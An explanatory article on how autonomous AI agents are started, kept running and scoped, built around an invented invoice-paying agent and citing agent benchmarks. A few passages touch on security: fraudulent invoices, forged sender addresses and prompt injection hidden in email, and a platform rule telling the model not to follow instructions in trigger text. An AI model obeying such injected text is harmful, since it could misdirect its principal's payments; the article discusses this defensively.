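# The operating scope of autonomous software agents: what starts them, how they keep running, for whom they act and what they can affect

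## What an autonomous software agent is and what sets its scope

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Such a program now usually relies on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to choose each action, such as opening a file, searching a website, sending an email or running a command. An agent's operating scope covers when it may run, for whom it may act and what it can affect. Two agents with the same model can differ greatly in scope. One might tidy a spreadsheet when its owner asks and then stop, while another might monitor a company's mailbox for months and prepare its payments.

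### Agents and ordinary programs

The word "agent" is older than language models, and computer scientists have never agreed on what it means. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compares ten existing definitions and proposes a broad one. It defines an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies because it reads a room's temperature and switches the heating, which changes the next reading. Franklin and Graesser accept that thermostats and bacteria are both agents under this definition, and concede that the class is "too large to be useful as is".

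Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent excludes an ordinary payroll program. The program takes in hours and produces payslips, but this month's payslips do not normally change what it reads next month, and it does nothing between runs (it "runs once and then goes into a coma"). A spell checker that a writer opens from a menu is excluded for the same reasons, but one that monitors the typing and corrects errors as they occur might qualify. Both spell checkers do the same task, so the task cannot be what makes a program an agent. Franklin and Graesser also ask about a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day of the month. A timer alone would probably not make it an agent under their definition, because its output still would not affect its later input.

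Later definitions are narrower. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, pursuit of a goal through several planned steps, and a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. These requirements exclude the thermostat, which plans nothing, and a basic chatbot, which only maps input to output. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) requires a language model, so conventional automation does not count however long it runs unattended. Its definition also requires an agent to keep state across interactions, make multi-step plans, use tools and be able to act without approval at each step.

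If lasting memory were strictly required, a coding agent that spent an hour rewriting a program unsupervised and then kept nothing would not be an agent. It seems better to treat persistence as a matter of degree. That would also fit how industry used the word before language models. Don Schuerman, chief technology officer of the workflow company Pegasystems, says in Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent?* that his firm has had "agents" for at least two decades, mostly background processes, and that language models have widened what such processes can do on their own.

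### How the loop works

A hypothetical wholesaler receives its suppliers' invoices by email. It sets up an agent that reads the mailbox, looks up the matching order in the accounting system and drafts a payment.

A language model cannot do this by itself, because it only takes in text or images and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. It calls the model, carries out the actions that the model requests and records the results. Each action goes through a tool, a function that the harness lets the model call. The invoice agent might have one tool for reading an email, one for finding an order and one for drafting a payment.

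*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invoice agent would follow the same one. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the new input, here an email with an invoice for 45 boxes, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, which here would be a search for the order. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. If the order was for 40 boxes, the model might then request a search of the mailbox for a message that explains the other five, and the harness would run that search and call the model once more. The harness stops when a response contains no tool call.

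Each new prompt in Codex contains the entire previous one, so the prompt grows with every tool call. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Bolin notes that a single request might lead to hundreds of tool calls and exceed that limit. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold.

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures, then requests two files, then an edit and another test run, which passes. Its fourth response is plain text saying that the work is complete, and the loop ends. The model chose each step after seeing the result of the last, whereas a programmer fixed the order of the steps in the payroll program. GitHub's documentation for its own coding agent calls the program around the model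 "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. By default, Anthropic's developer kit does not limit the number of cycles or their cost.

The harness still controls whether a requested action happens. A developer who uses Anthropic's kit can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. If the harness refuses a call, the run keeps going. The model receives the refusal as the result of that call and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not continue.

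A run is one stretch of work, from whatever starts the agent to the point where it stops. (Engineers also use the word "turn", but it is best avoided because Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the reply, while Anthropic uses it for one round of tool calls.) A run takes place within a session, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. The execution environment is everything available to the agent during the run: the computer, its files, network connections, tools and passwords.

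These parts can run on separate machines. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the session, the harness and the environment for running code into one container, a sealed-off package of software. When the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then moved the session log out of the container, so that a new harness can resume from the last recorded event after a crash. They also moved passwords and access tokens out of reach of the code the model writes.

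### Three meanings of "independent"

Calling an agent independent may mean that no person started it, that no person approves its steps, or that it has its own identity or authority. An agent can be independent in any one of these ways without the other two.

Claude Duet, which Anthropic announced in October 2026 for professionals and small-business owners, can start work on its own but has limited autonomy otherwise. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Duet checks the user's email, calendar and other apps every few hours without waiting for a prompt. It works through accounts the user has connected, so it relies on the user's access to those services. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports that Duet needs the user's approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document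 or deletes a file. An automatic classifier clears lesser actions without asking the user.

A coding agent can run unsupervised even if it starts only when a person asks. For example, a developer types a request, approves all the file and test tools in advance and goes to lunch. The agent spends the next half hour reading and editing files and running tests on the developer's machine, under the developer's account.

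An agent can have its own identity without the other kinds of independence. Suppose the wholesaler gives the invoice agent its own user account in the accounting system, so the change log shows the agent's name, but the bookkeeper starts it by hand and confirms each entry before it goes in. A new clerk on probation works in much the same way. Franklin and Graesser noted that "agent" can mean one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission. They based their definition on the first meaning, so it doesn't help determine whose rights an agent uses.

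In practice, the different kinds of independence often occur together, which may be why people conflate them. AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* describes "routines" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A routine combines a prompt, a code repository and a trigger such as a schedule, and the agent then runs to completion whether or not the developer's laptop is open. Nobody is present when it starts or while it runs. But a developer could keep the schedule and add an approval step, or start the agent manually and leave it to run unattended.

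### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by what remains for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice that developers can make separately from how capable the model is. To show this, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same while varying the user's role across five levels. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

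As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent offers search terms or summarises a report on demand. As a collaborator, the user splits the plan with the agent, works alongside it and can take over any part. As a consultant, the user gives views on direction when asked, while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause the agent or request changes but may have no way to take over. As an approver, the user deals with the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a login page, or needs consent for a consequential step. As an observer, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

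If the wholesaler's bookkeeper releases each payment that the agent has drafted, the bookkeeper is an approver and could catch a mistake at that point. This is weaker protection than it sounds because, as Feng and colleagues note, approvals can decay into rubber-stamping. They also conclude that an agent that needs a single simple approval to earn revenue poses similar risks to one that can earn it alone.

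The user's role does not specify what started the agent. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI system that issues the initial request, so their scheme starts from a request. But the invoice agent starts when a supplier's email arrives, without the bookkeeper asking for anything. The bookkeeper would still be an approver if the agent ran every night at two or only when someone clicked a button. The definition could even be read to mean that the supplier is the user, since the supplier's email started the agent, but no firm would want that.

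The role also doesn't determine what the agent can affect. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy, but it can do very little. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has lower autonomy but could do far more damage. The level of autonomy alone is therefore little guide to what could go wrong. Feng and colleagues account for this in their proposal for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would hold only for a given model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

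Li and colleagues divide the matter further, using six axes, with separate ones for the level of human control, execution, tools and deployment. Under their scheme, eight agent platforms had eight different profiles. This is not a very demanding test, since six axes allow many more than eight profiles, but keeping the axes separate is sensible for the reasons shown by the calculator example.

### Four questions about the invoice agent

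The wholesaler's agent starts a run when an email arrives. The trigger could also be a person's request, a scheduled time or a call from another agent. The choice of trigger affects who can start the agent. With an email trigger, anyone who knows the address can start it, including a fraudster with a false invoice. A timed check gives outsiders less control over when the agent runs, but the agent can miss updates between checks, as Business Today reports of Duet.

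Whatever an agent keeps from one run to the next is its persistent state. The harness may shut down completely once it has saved a draft payment, but if the agent keeps a list of the invoices it has handled, it can avoid paying a second copy of the same invoice next week. If it also keeps a false note that a supplier has changed banks, every later payment to that supplier is at risk. An agent can be always on without a process that is always running. Cloudflare, which hosts such agents, describes a long-running agent as one that "exists continuously but runs intermittently".

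An agent uses the authority of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Here the principal is presumably the firm, even if the bookkeeper set up the agent. The firm has delegated some of its rights to the agent, which may read invoices and draft payments. But the accounting system enforces only the limits of the agent's credential, which is the password, key or token that proves a request is authorised. If the agent logs in with the bookkeeper's password, it can do whatever the bookkeeper can, and the accounting system cannot distinguish its entries from the bookkeeper's.

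An agent's reach, meaning what it can affect, can extend beyond its listed duties. The firm may run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer with restricted access to everything else, but the sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin explains that in Codex it applies only to the tool that Codex itself provides for running commands, and that tools a user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The invoice agent's connection to the accounting system might well be such an outside tool. If that connection can release payments as well as draft them, the agent's reach includes the firm's bank account, even if the prompt tells the model only to draft payments, because that instruction does not block the model from releasing them.

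## What starts a run: requests, schedules, events and heartbeats

The invoice agent starts when an email arrives, but the wholesaler could have set it up to start in several other ways. The choice of trigger affects when the agent runs, what information the model starts with, and how the trigger can fail.

Claude Code's routines and OpenClaw together cover most of the ways a run can start. Anthropic launched routines as a research preview in April 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, 2026). It now calls them "cloud scheduled tasks", but the older name is clearer because a routine doesn't need a schedule. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and usually message through chat apps.

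### A person's request

When someone types a request, that person decides that work should begin. The model receives the message along with anything earlier in the same session. If something is missing, it can ask, since the person is probably still there. But nothing happens until somebody remembers to make a request. If the wholesaler's bookkeeper goes on holiday for two weeks, invoices pile up in the mailbox.

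A request can be an emoji reaction instead of a written message. *Building an internal agent* describes one company's agent that turns a Slack conversation into a ticket when an employee reacts with a certain emoji. In channels the agent joined automatically, it responds only when someone mentions it directly, to avoid becoming a nuisance.

A live request can also give consent, which a saved one can't. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats the saved prompt as its assignment when a routine starts. But the prompt proves only that an authorised session stored it earlier, so it doesn't count as approval for anything that needs consent during the run. The bookkeeper approves a payment by typing "pay this one" in June. Under Anthropic's rule, an instruction saved in March to pay any invoice that matches its order would not count as approval.

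### Fixed schedules

With a schedule, a clock starts each run at a time someone chose in advance. Engineers often call scheduled runs cron jobs, after the Unix program cron, and write the timing in cron's five fields (minute, hour, day of the month, month and weekday). In OpenClaw, scheduled jobs are called "automations". According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, the scheduler wakes the agent and can send the output to a chat, to another service or nowhere.

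When a schedule starts a run, the model receives the saved prompt and perhaps some history, but no information about what has happened since the last run. An invoice agent, for example, would have to work out which emails were new. Anthropic therefore advises developers to write a self-contained prompt that explains what success looks like.

Simple mistakes can make a schedule start an agent at the wrong time. Claude Code reads a plain five-field expression in UTC, while OpenClaw uses the time zone of the machine it runs on. An expression for 9 a.m. on weekdays would start a London firm's agent at 10 a.m. in summer under Claude Code, and at 9 a.m. under OpenClaw if the computer's clock was on London time. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* warns that an expression that looks like "9 a.m. on the 15th, if it's a Monday" fires on every 15th and every Monday, five or six times a month instead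 of at most once.

Some runs never start. Claude Code skips a routine's runs when the user's connection to GitHub, the code-hosting service, has expired, and it turns the routine off if the connection isn't restored within 72 hours. OpenClaw's schedules survive a restart, but they fire only while its main program, the Gateway, is running. In the Agents of Chaos study, heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to fire. A run can also start on time and achieve nothing. Anthropic marks a run as "succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if Claude couldn't do the work, so someone has to read the transcript to find out whether the work was done.

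Runs can also overlap if one takes longer than the interval between them, and both might then pick up the same invoice. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes built-in protection against overlap for jobs that repeat at a fixed interval, but not for cron jobs. However, if an agent's code sets the same cron schedule every time the agent starts, Cloudflare returns the existing schedule instead of creating a duplicate.

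### Events from other services

An event trigger starts a run when something happens outside the agent. The owner chooses which events count, and anyone who causes one of them starts a run. The event often arrives as a webhook, a message that one online service sends to another when something happens.

A routine can respond to two kinds of outside event. A GitHub trigger starts a run when, for example, someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Each event gets its own session, so two updates to the same pull request produce two runs that don't share a history. An API trigger gives the routine its own web address and a secret token, and any program with the token can start the routine and include text in the call. For example, a monitoring tool could send the details of an error.

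Claude Code labels that text as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the routine's prompt says to. This is a sensible precaution, but if the developer forgets to mention the text in the prompt, the run will start and the model will treat the alert as background information.

Rate limits can also cause events to be lost. Anthropic limits how many GitHub events can start runs each hour and drops any above the limit until it resets. A similar limit on the invoice agent would be most likely to drop invoices at the end of the month, when many suppliers send them at once.

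### The event inbox

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) warns against letting each source of events call the agent directly, because two events that arrive together can start competing runs and a crash can lose an event. Anthropic recommends an event inbox, in which a handler writes incoming messages to a durable list of events, usually a database table, and a background program called a worker reads the list and starts the runs.

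In the invented invoice example, the email service sends a webhook when a supplier's message arrives. The handler adds a row to the table with the status "waiting", then replies that it has received the event. This takes a fraction of a second because the handler doesn't call the model. The worker finds the row, changes its status to "in progress" and starts a run. When the run ends, the worker changes the status to "done".

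If the computer crashes halfway through the run, the row is still marked "in progress", and the worker can restart the job once it has been marked that way for too long. If the handler crashes before it writes the row, the email service gets no reply and will usually send the webhook again. With a direct call, the email service might already have received its reply before the crash, and the only record of the event would be lost with the program's memory.

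If a supplier sends an invoice and then a corrected version a second later, direct calls would start two runs at almost the same time. If both runs checked the accounting system before either wrote to it, the firm would end up with two draft payments. A single worker takes the events in order, so the second run can find the first run's draft. With several workers, each would have to claim a row so that the others leave it alone, and the firm would still have to process events about the same supplier one at a time.

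OpenClaw applies the same idea on a smaller scale to jobs that respond to a continuous stream of output from another program. It allows one run at a time and keeps one waiting batch. New lines of output join that batch, so the queue of runs can't keep growing when many events arrive.

### Duplicate delivery

Suppose the handler saves the event but its reply gets lost on the network. The email service can't distinguish a lost reply from a lost webhook, so it sends the webhook again. Under this approach, called at-least-once delivery, the sender repeats a message until it receives an acknowledgement, so some messages arrive twice. The sender can still give up eventually, so delivery isn't guaranteed. Sending each message only once avoids duplicates but loses some events. The wholesaler could fail to pay a supplier if an event is lost, or pay twice if it is duplicated.

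The usual remedy is a unique event identifier. The email service attaches the same identifier to every copy of a webhook, and the handler doesn't add a row if it already has one with that identifier. Comparing the contents wouldn't work as well, because a cleaning company might send two genuine invoices for the same amount with the same wording.

Even with this identifier, a retry could pay an invoice twice if the agent released the payment and then crashed before the worker marked the event as done. The payment request therefore needs its own identifier, perhaps the supplier's name plus the invoice number, which the accounting system can check before it sends any money. This check would also catch an invoice that a supplier emails twice, which the event identifiers would miss because each email has a different one. Engineers call such a request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no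 further effect.

OpenClaw handles a failed run differently depending on what started it. If a stream of output started the run, OpenClaw doesn't retry it, because doing the job twice may not have the same effect as doing it once. Users can also write a small script, called a condition watcher, that decides whether a run should start. If a run started by a watcher fails, OpenClaw discards the watcher's record of the change, so the next check can start the run again. OpenClaw's guidance is therefore to limit the script to read-only checks, but the run itself could still repeat anything it did before failing, such as making a payment.

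### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a regular wake-up at which the agent decides whether there is anything to do. A timer starts the run, as with a schedule, but the prompt is much more open-ended. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs every 30 minutes by default, normally in the agent's main session, so the model has the recent conversation as well as a short set of notes.

In OpenClaw's documentation from before version 2026.8.1, the default prompt instructs the model to read a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and avoid repeating tasks from earlier chats. One sample checklist includes a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needs attention, the model must reply "HEARTBEAT_OK", which OpenClaw hides from the user.

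This can fail silently. Under the older rules, OpenClaw discarded the whole reply if the code came at the start or end and the rest was no longer than 300 characters. If a model checked the mailbox and replied "HEARTBEAT_OK, but the electricity invoice is due tomorrow", the user would not have seen the warning. OpenClaw instructed models to leave the code out of alerts, but a model could include it by mistake. OpenClaw also skipped heartbeats outside the user's chosen hours, during other work and when the checklist was empty.

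OpenClaw version 2026.8.1 made two changes that leave less for the model to decide. It moved recurring checks with their own timing from the heartbeat to ordinary scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Automation* now recommends a scheduled job for checking an inbox every half hour, and the heartbeat for general awareness of the main conversation. The same version also removed an experiment in which OpenClaw picked out follow-ups from conversations and raised them at a later heartbeat, so users now have to create such reminders explicitly.

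At the end of a recurring job's run, the model can propose when the next run should happen, and OpenClaw keeps the proposal within limits the user has set. The invoice agent might check every 15 minutes on the last day of the month and every four hours the rest of the time. If a run fails, OpenClaw ignores the proposal and follows the normal retry rules.

Other developers use the word "heartbeat" differently. In Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat is one instruction that the user writes, such as a request to check a software deployment every ten minutes. The harness adds this instruction to the current conversation as an ordinary user message whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed. This leaves less to the model than OpenClaw's heartbeat does, because the user has already chosen the task.

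### Calls from another agent

An agent can also start another agent's run. For example, OpenClaw's main agent can launch a sub-agent and wait for its answer. The second agent often has only the information that the first one put in its request.

Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent whether a supplier's bank details are correct, but doesn't mention that the email came from an unfamiliar address. The second agent then has no particular reason to check the address. It also can't easily tell whether the bookkeeper or a fraudster's email started the work, because it receives the same kind of request from the invoice agent in both cases. The original trigger still matters two or three calls later, but information about it can be lost by then.

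An agent can start another agent that belongs to a different product. A routine's API trigger, for example, accepts a call from any program with the right token, which could be an agent. Two agents that can start each other could keep doing so indefinitely if nothing limits them.

### What it costs to keep checking

Engineers call repeated checking "polling". Suppose the wholesaler's agent polls the mailbox every 30 minutes, which makes 48 runs a day (all the wholesaler's figures are invented). If emails arrive evenly over time, each waits an average of 15 minutes before the agent finds it.

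Suppose also that six emails arrive each day. At most six of the 48 checks can find something new, so at least 42 find nothing. If each empty check uses 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that model providers count to measure use), together they use at least 42 × 5,000 = 210,000 tokens a day. An event trigger would start only six runs, one for each email.

OpenClaw's older documentation estimates 2,000 to 5,000 tokens for a heartbeat in a fresh session, so 5,000 is a reasonable figure. With the full conversation history included, the estimate rises to about 100,000, and 42 empty checks would use 4.2 million tokens. Claude Code wouldn't allow a half-hourly routine, because it rejects schedules more frequent than hourly. An hourly check would run 24 times a day with an average wait of 30 minutes, and at least 18 of those checks would be empty, using at least 90,000 tokens.

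Most of this waste comes from using a language model to check for mail, which a few lines of ordinary code can do. OpenClaw's condition watchers use a script that can run as often as every 30 seconds, and OpenClaw calls the model only if the script reports a change. The 42 empty checks would then use no tokens, so the case against polling applies mostly when a model does the checking. However, OpenClaw warns that a watcher that goes quiet when its check fails "looks healthy while broken". If the mailbox password expired and the script reported no new mail, the bookkeeper would see nothing unusual until a supplier complained.

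Polling is the only choice when the source doesn't send events, which may be true of an old accounting system or a supplier's website. It is also better when the agent should handle many items together. If the wholesaler pays its suppliers every Friday, one run can process the week's invoices and might notice that two of them refer to the same order. Six separate runs a day would make that harder. A 15-minute delay also matters little when a supplier allows 30 days for payment. A firm can use both methods, because a routine can have several triggers. Events could start most runs, and a nightly check could find any events that got lost.

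### Who can start the agent

If a routine responds to every new pull request on a public code project, anyone who can open one can start the routine, just as anyone who knows the invoice address can start the wholesaler's agent. Sender checks and event filters are therefore part of the agent's operating scope, even though they run before the model does.

Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* lists the filters available for pull requests, which include the author, title, description, branches and labels. The person who opens a pull request writes its title, so anyone who knows that a filter looks for the word "hotfix" can get past it. A filter on the author is much harder to get around because it relies on GitHub's login system. In one of Anthropic's examples, a run starts only when a maintainer adds a particular label, so a person decides whether it goes ahead. Without any filter, an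 outsider could also send enough events to reach the routine's hourly limit, and Claude Code would then drop genuine ones.

The service that delivers the event should prove its identity as well. *Building an internal agent* describes using access tokens where possible, and Slack's method of verifying requests where Slack can't send a token. Verification shows that the message came from Slack, but not that the person who triggered it had good intentions. Likewise, a genuine webhook from the email provider might be triggered by a fraudulent email.

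OpenClaw recommends an email trigger that checks the sender and reads the message in an isolated session. The wholesaler could limit its agent to the addresses of known suppliers and leave a new supplier's first invoice to the bookkeeper. This seems clearly better than accepting email from anyone. But a thief could still pass the check by forging a supplier's address, if the mail system doesn't verify it, or by using a supplier's real mailbox. An email from an approved address can also contain a prompt injection, text that the model wrongly treats as instructions.

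### Knowing when to act without being asked

A heartbeat is useful only if the model can tell when something needs doing. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later at the right moment, such as posting a letter on the way to work. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in chat models.

In each test, the user mentions a fact early on without asking for a reminder. In one example, the user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello. Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 scenarios by hand, expanded them to 488 with a language model and made 1,265 tests from them. In some tests, the user's last message also contains an unrelated request. In others, the problem has already been resolved (for example, the cello is out of the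 boot), and the model should not give a reminder.

| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, with another request | No reminder needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% | 83.2% |

GPT-5.2 rarely missed a needed reminder, but it gave one in more than half of the cases where none was needed. The overall score hides this because 976 of the 1,265 tests require a reminder. A model that gave a reminder in every test would score 77%, as long as it gave the right one whenever one was needed. If the two kinds of test counted equally, Qwen3-235B would score slightly higher than GPT-5.2, at about 71% to 69%.

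The main problem seems to be raising the fact unprompted, rather than remembering it. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the earlier fact, it answered at least 98% correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave the reminder unprompted over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations, but under 40% of the time in the longest. Explicit requests helped a lot. In the tests about keeping track of objects and settings, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder 57.4% of the time when the user only mentioned the fact, and every time when the user also asked for a warning. The bookkeeper would probably do better to write "tell me if a supplier's bank details change" than to mention in passing that one supplier is moving banks.

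*TriggerBench* is only indirect evidence about heartbeats, because the models were responding to a user who had just written to them. Liu and Gabriel (2026) tested heartbeats more directly in *PM-Bench*, a simulated week of 80 steps in which agents had 81 tasks to do at the right moment, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. For 15 of the tasks, the agent could learn that the moment had come only by checking a source such as its email. Some agents received a heartbeat every 30 or 60 simulated minutes, which reminded them to consider checking. Others could switch the heartbeat on or off themselves.

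Liu and Gabriel's score, which penalises missed tasks and wrong actions, averaged 60.0% across eight models without a heartbeat, 56.6% with an hourly one and 57.8% with a half-hourly one. The half-hourly heartbeat raised total wrong actions from 199 to 489. It also gave the best single-agent result on tasks that depended on sources other than the clock, but the agents still completed only 15.8% of them. More frequent heartbeats seem to have made the agents act more often without making them much better at choosing when to act.

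The optional heartbeat had the best average, at 65.1%. Most of the gain over having no heartbeat came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The average for the other seven models rose only from 62.6% to 64.1%, and three of them did worse. Liu and Gabriel ran each combination on the same simulated week, so a difference of a point or two means little. The finding that fixed heartbeats led to more wrong actions is probably more reliable.

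Timing is hard to score because an agent can act too early as well as too late. *HALO* (2026), another benchmark for agents that act unprompted, requires scenarios to include a point when acting would be unacceptably early and a later point when it would be unacceptably late. With an invoice, for example, it might be too early to pay before the goods have arrived and too late to pay after the due date.

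An agent can also act on schedule after its permission has ended. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a scheduled action authorised last week may no longer be allowed today, and that benchmarks almost never test whether an agent can tell. *PM-Bench* includes a similar test, in which users cancel, replace or reschedule 11 tasks during the week. No set-up scored above 47.2% on the affected tasks. If the wholesaler stopped using a supplier on Tuesday, a Friday payment that the agent had scheduled on Monday might well go out anyway.

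## How an agent persists between runs

A payment that an agent schedules on Monday can go out on Friday only if something stores the schedule in between. The agent's notes, permissions and list of handled invoices also have to be stored to last between runs. Storing this information matters much more for persistence than keeping a program running the whole time.

### What "always on" means

According to Anthropic, "always on" describes only the user's experience. The agent is asleep most of the time, meaning that nothing calls the model and the agent uses no tokens. When an event wakes it, the agent does a run, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. The loop inside each run is the same as for any other agent, but the surrounding software is different. That software controls when the agent wakes, what carries over between runs and how its work reaches the user.

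Cloudflare, which describes an agent as existing continuously but running intermittently, emphasizes identity more. Each agent has a permanent name, and every email, web request or alarm for that name goes to the same agent with the same saved data. The wholesaler's invoice agent would be the same agent in June as in March, even if its program had run for only a few hours in total.

*Always-On Agents* makes persistent state the defining property. An agent must keep its identity across restarts, hold lasting information that it can change, and use that information in later actions. An agent that runs only once a day can meet all three conditions. A program that runs continuously but clears its memory after each request can't, and neither can one that writes notes but never reads them, because information from earlier runs or requests doesn't affect what they do next.

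*Always-On Agents* counts a chatbot that remembers its user's preferences as always on, even if it only ever answers messages. Anthropic would not, because it also expects an always-on agent to act without direct supervision. The narrower meaning is closer to how most people use the phrase, so here an always-on agent is one that persists indefinitely and can act without a new request. The wider definition is more useful for finding risks, though, because an outdated preference can cause the same mistake whether a person or an email started the run.

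### Agents that do run continuously

Some agents run all the time. Cognizant's *Continuous and Trigger-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that run on the nodes of a telecom network, using open-source models on the same machines. They don't have to call a model in a distant data centre, so they can respond faster when a decision needs only local information. Regional agents above them combine information from many nodes, for example to balance traffic across a wider area.

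Most of this speed comes from having the model nearby, and an agent with a nearby model could still stop between faults. Running continuously helps when starting up would be slow. A language model can take many seconds to load from disk, so a node that has to react within a second or two needs to keep the model in memory. However, in Cognizant's sample incident report, an overloaded processor returns to normal within 10 minutes and a burst of lost packets is under control within five. An agent that took a few seconds to start could probably have done as well.

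A "continuous" agent can also be one that is called in a fast loop. Cognizant's small demonstration calls an agent every 10 seconds to add one to a counter. Cognizant suggests the same design for farms, where decisions are less frequent and the case for a constant process is presumably weaker. The case is weaker still for invoices due in 30 days. Cloudflare points out that on a conventional server, an agent that works 1% of the time costs as much as one that works constantly.

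### The sleep and wake cycle

Suppose the wholesaler runs its invoice agent on Cloudflare. When a supplier's email arrives at 10:00, Cloudflare starts the agent's program, loads its saved data from a small database and passes it the email. The harness calls the model, the run proceeds as usual, and the program saves the number of the draft payment. If nothing else happens for about two minutes, Cloudflare removes the program from memory, which is called hibernation. The agent then uses no computing time until the next event.

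Everything in the database survives hibernation, including the agent's saved state, tables, schedules and checkpoints. The agent loses variables that existed only in memory, running timers, requests still waiting for a reply and any code that was waiting for something to finish. A programmer could easily make the mistake of setting an ordinary timer to chase a supplier in three days. The timer would disappear when the agent hibernated, perhaps two minutes later, but a schedule saved in the database would wake the agent on the right day.

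A crash or a software update can also stop the program partway through a run, with no chance to save anything first. The developer therefore has to design the program to save important information as it works rather than only at the end.

Some jobs outlast the idle limit, which Cloudflare puts at roughly 70 to 140 seconds. A developer can keep the agent awake for a few minutes while it waits for a slow reply from the model. For longer waits, the agent should record what it is waiting for and hibernate. If a payment needs the bookkeeper's approval and she is away until Thursday, her approval can arrive as a new event and wake the agent. When an outside service can't send an event, the agent can schedule its own checks. In Cloudflare's example, these start one minute apart and gradually move to ten minutes apart.

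### Picking up unfinished work

A checkpoint is a saved record of how far a job has got. In an example from Cloudflare, an agent saves one checkpoint when it has gathered what it needs for a task and another when it has the result. If it crashes after saving only the first, it does the task again. If it had already saved the result, it only needs to mark the task as complete. The developer has to write the recovery code that chooses between these, because Cloudflare doesn't do so automatically.

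An agent can still crash after it has acted but before it has saved the checkpoint. If it then repeats a payment request, a unique payment identifier prevents a duplicate payment only if the repeated request has the same identifier. *Always-On Agents* describes a study of this problem, ACR-Fence, which found that an agent can write a slightly different request after a restart. The outside service then treats the request as new, so the agent might repeat an irreversible action or reuse a permission it had already used up. It is safer for ordinary code to build the identifier from the invoice, and for the harness to save the result of each irreversible action and reuse it after a restart.

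When an agent resumes, the model also needs context about the task it was working on. Cloudflare suggests three ways to provide it. The harness can resend the whole conversation, which is simple but makes the model process all of it again. It can save a short note before hibernating, such as "if approved, release the payment; if refused, write to the supplier". Or it can keep a structured plan and tell the model that it is on step three of seven and that the approval has just arrived. Cloudflare considers the plan the most robust option because it helps the agent recover after an interruption and also gives the model the context it needs. A person can also review the plan before the work starts.

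But a plan can go out of date while the agent sleeps. If the supplier withdraws the invoice on Wednesday and the bookkeeper approves it on Thursday, the next step in the plan is still to release the payment. The plan needs a step that checks the invoice again after the wait. For conversations, Cloudflare suggests that if a reply broke off more than a few minutes ago, developers may want to save the partial reply but not continue it automatically, since the user may no longer expect it.

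### Separating the log, the harness and the sandbox

The early version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, kept the session log, harness and sandbox in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. Failures were also hard to diagnose, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same in the event stream that engineers could watch from outside. To find the cause, an engineer had to open the container, which often held a customer's data.

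Anthropic then separated the three parts. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool. If the sandbox fails, the model's call returns an error, and if the model tries again, the harness can set up a new sandbox from a standard recipe. A new harness can resume from the session log, so nothing inside the old one needs to be preserved.

A full log also helps when a conversation becomes too long for the model. Harnesses usually shorten the history, but it's hard to know which details a later step will need. Because the log is stored outside the model's context, the harness can fetch older events, such as the messages just before a payment.

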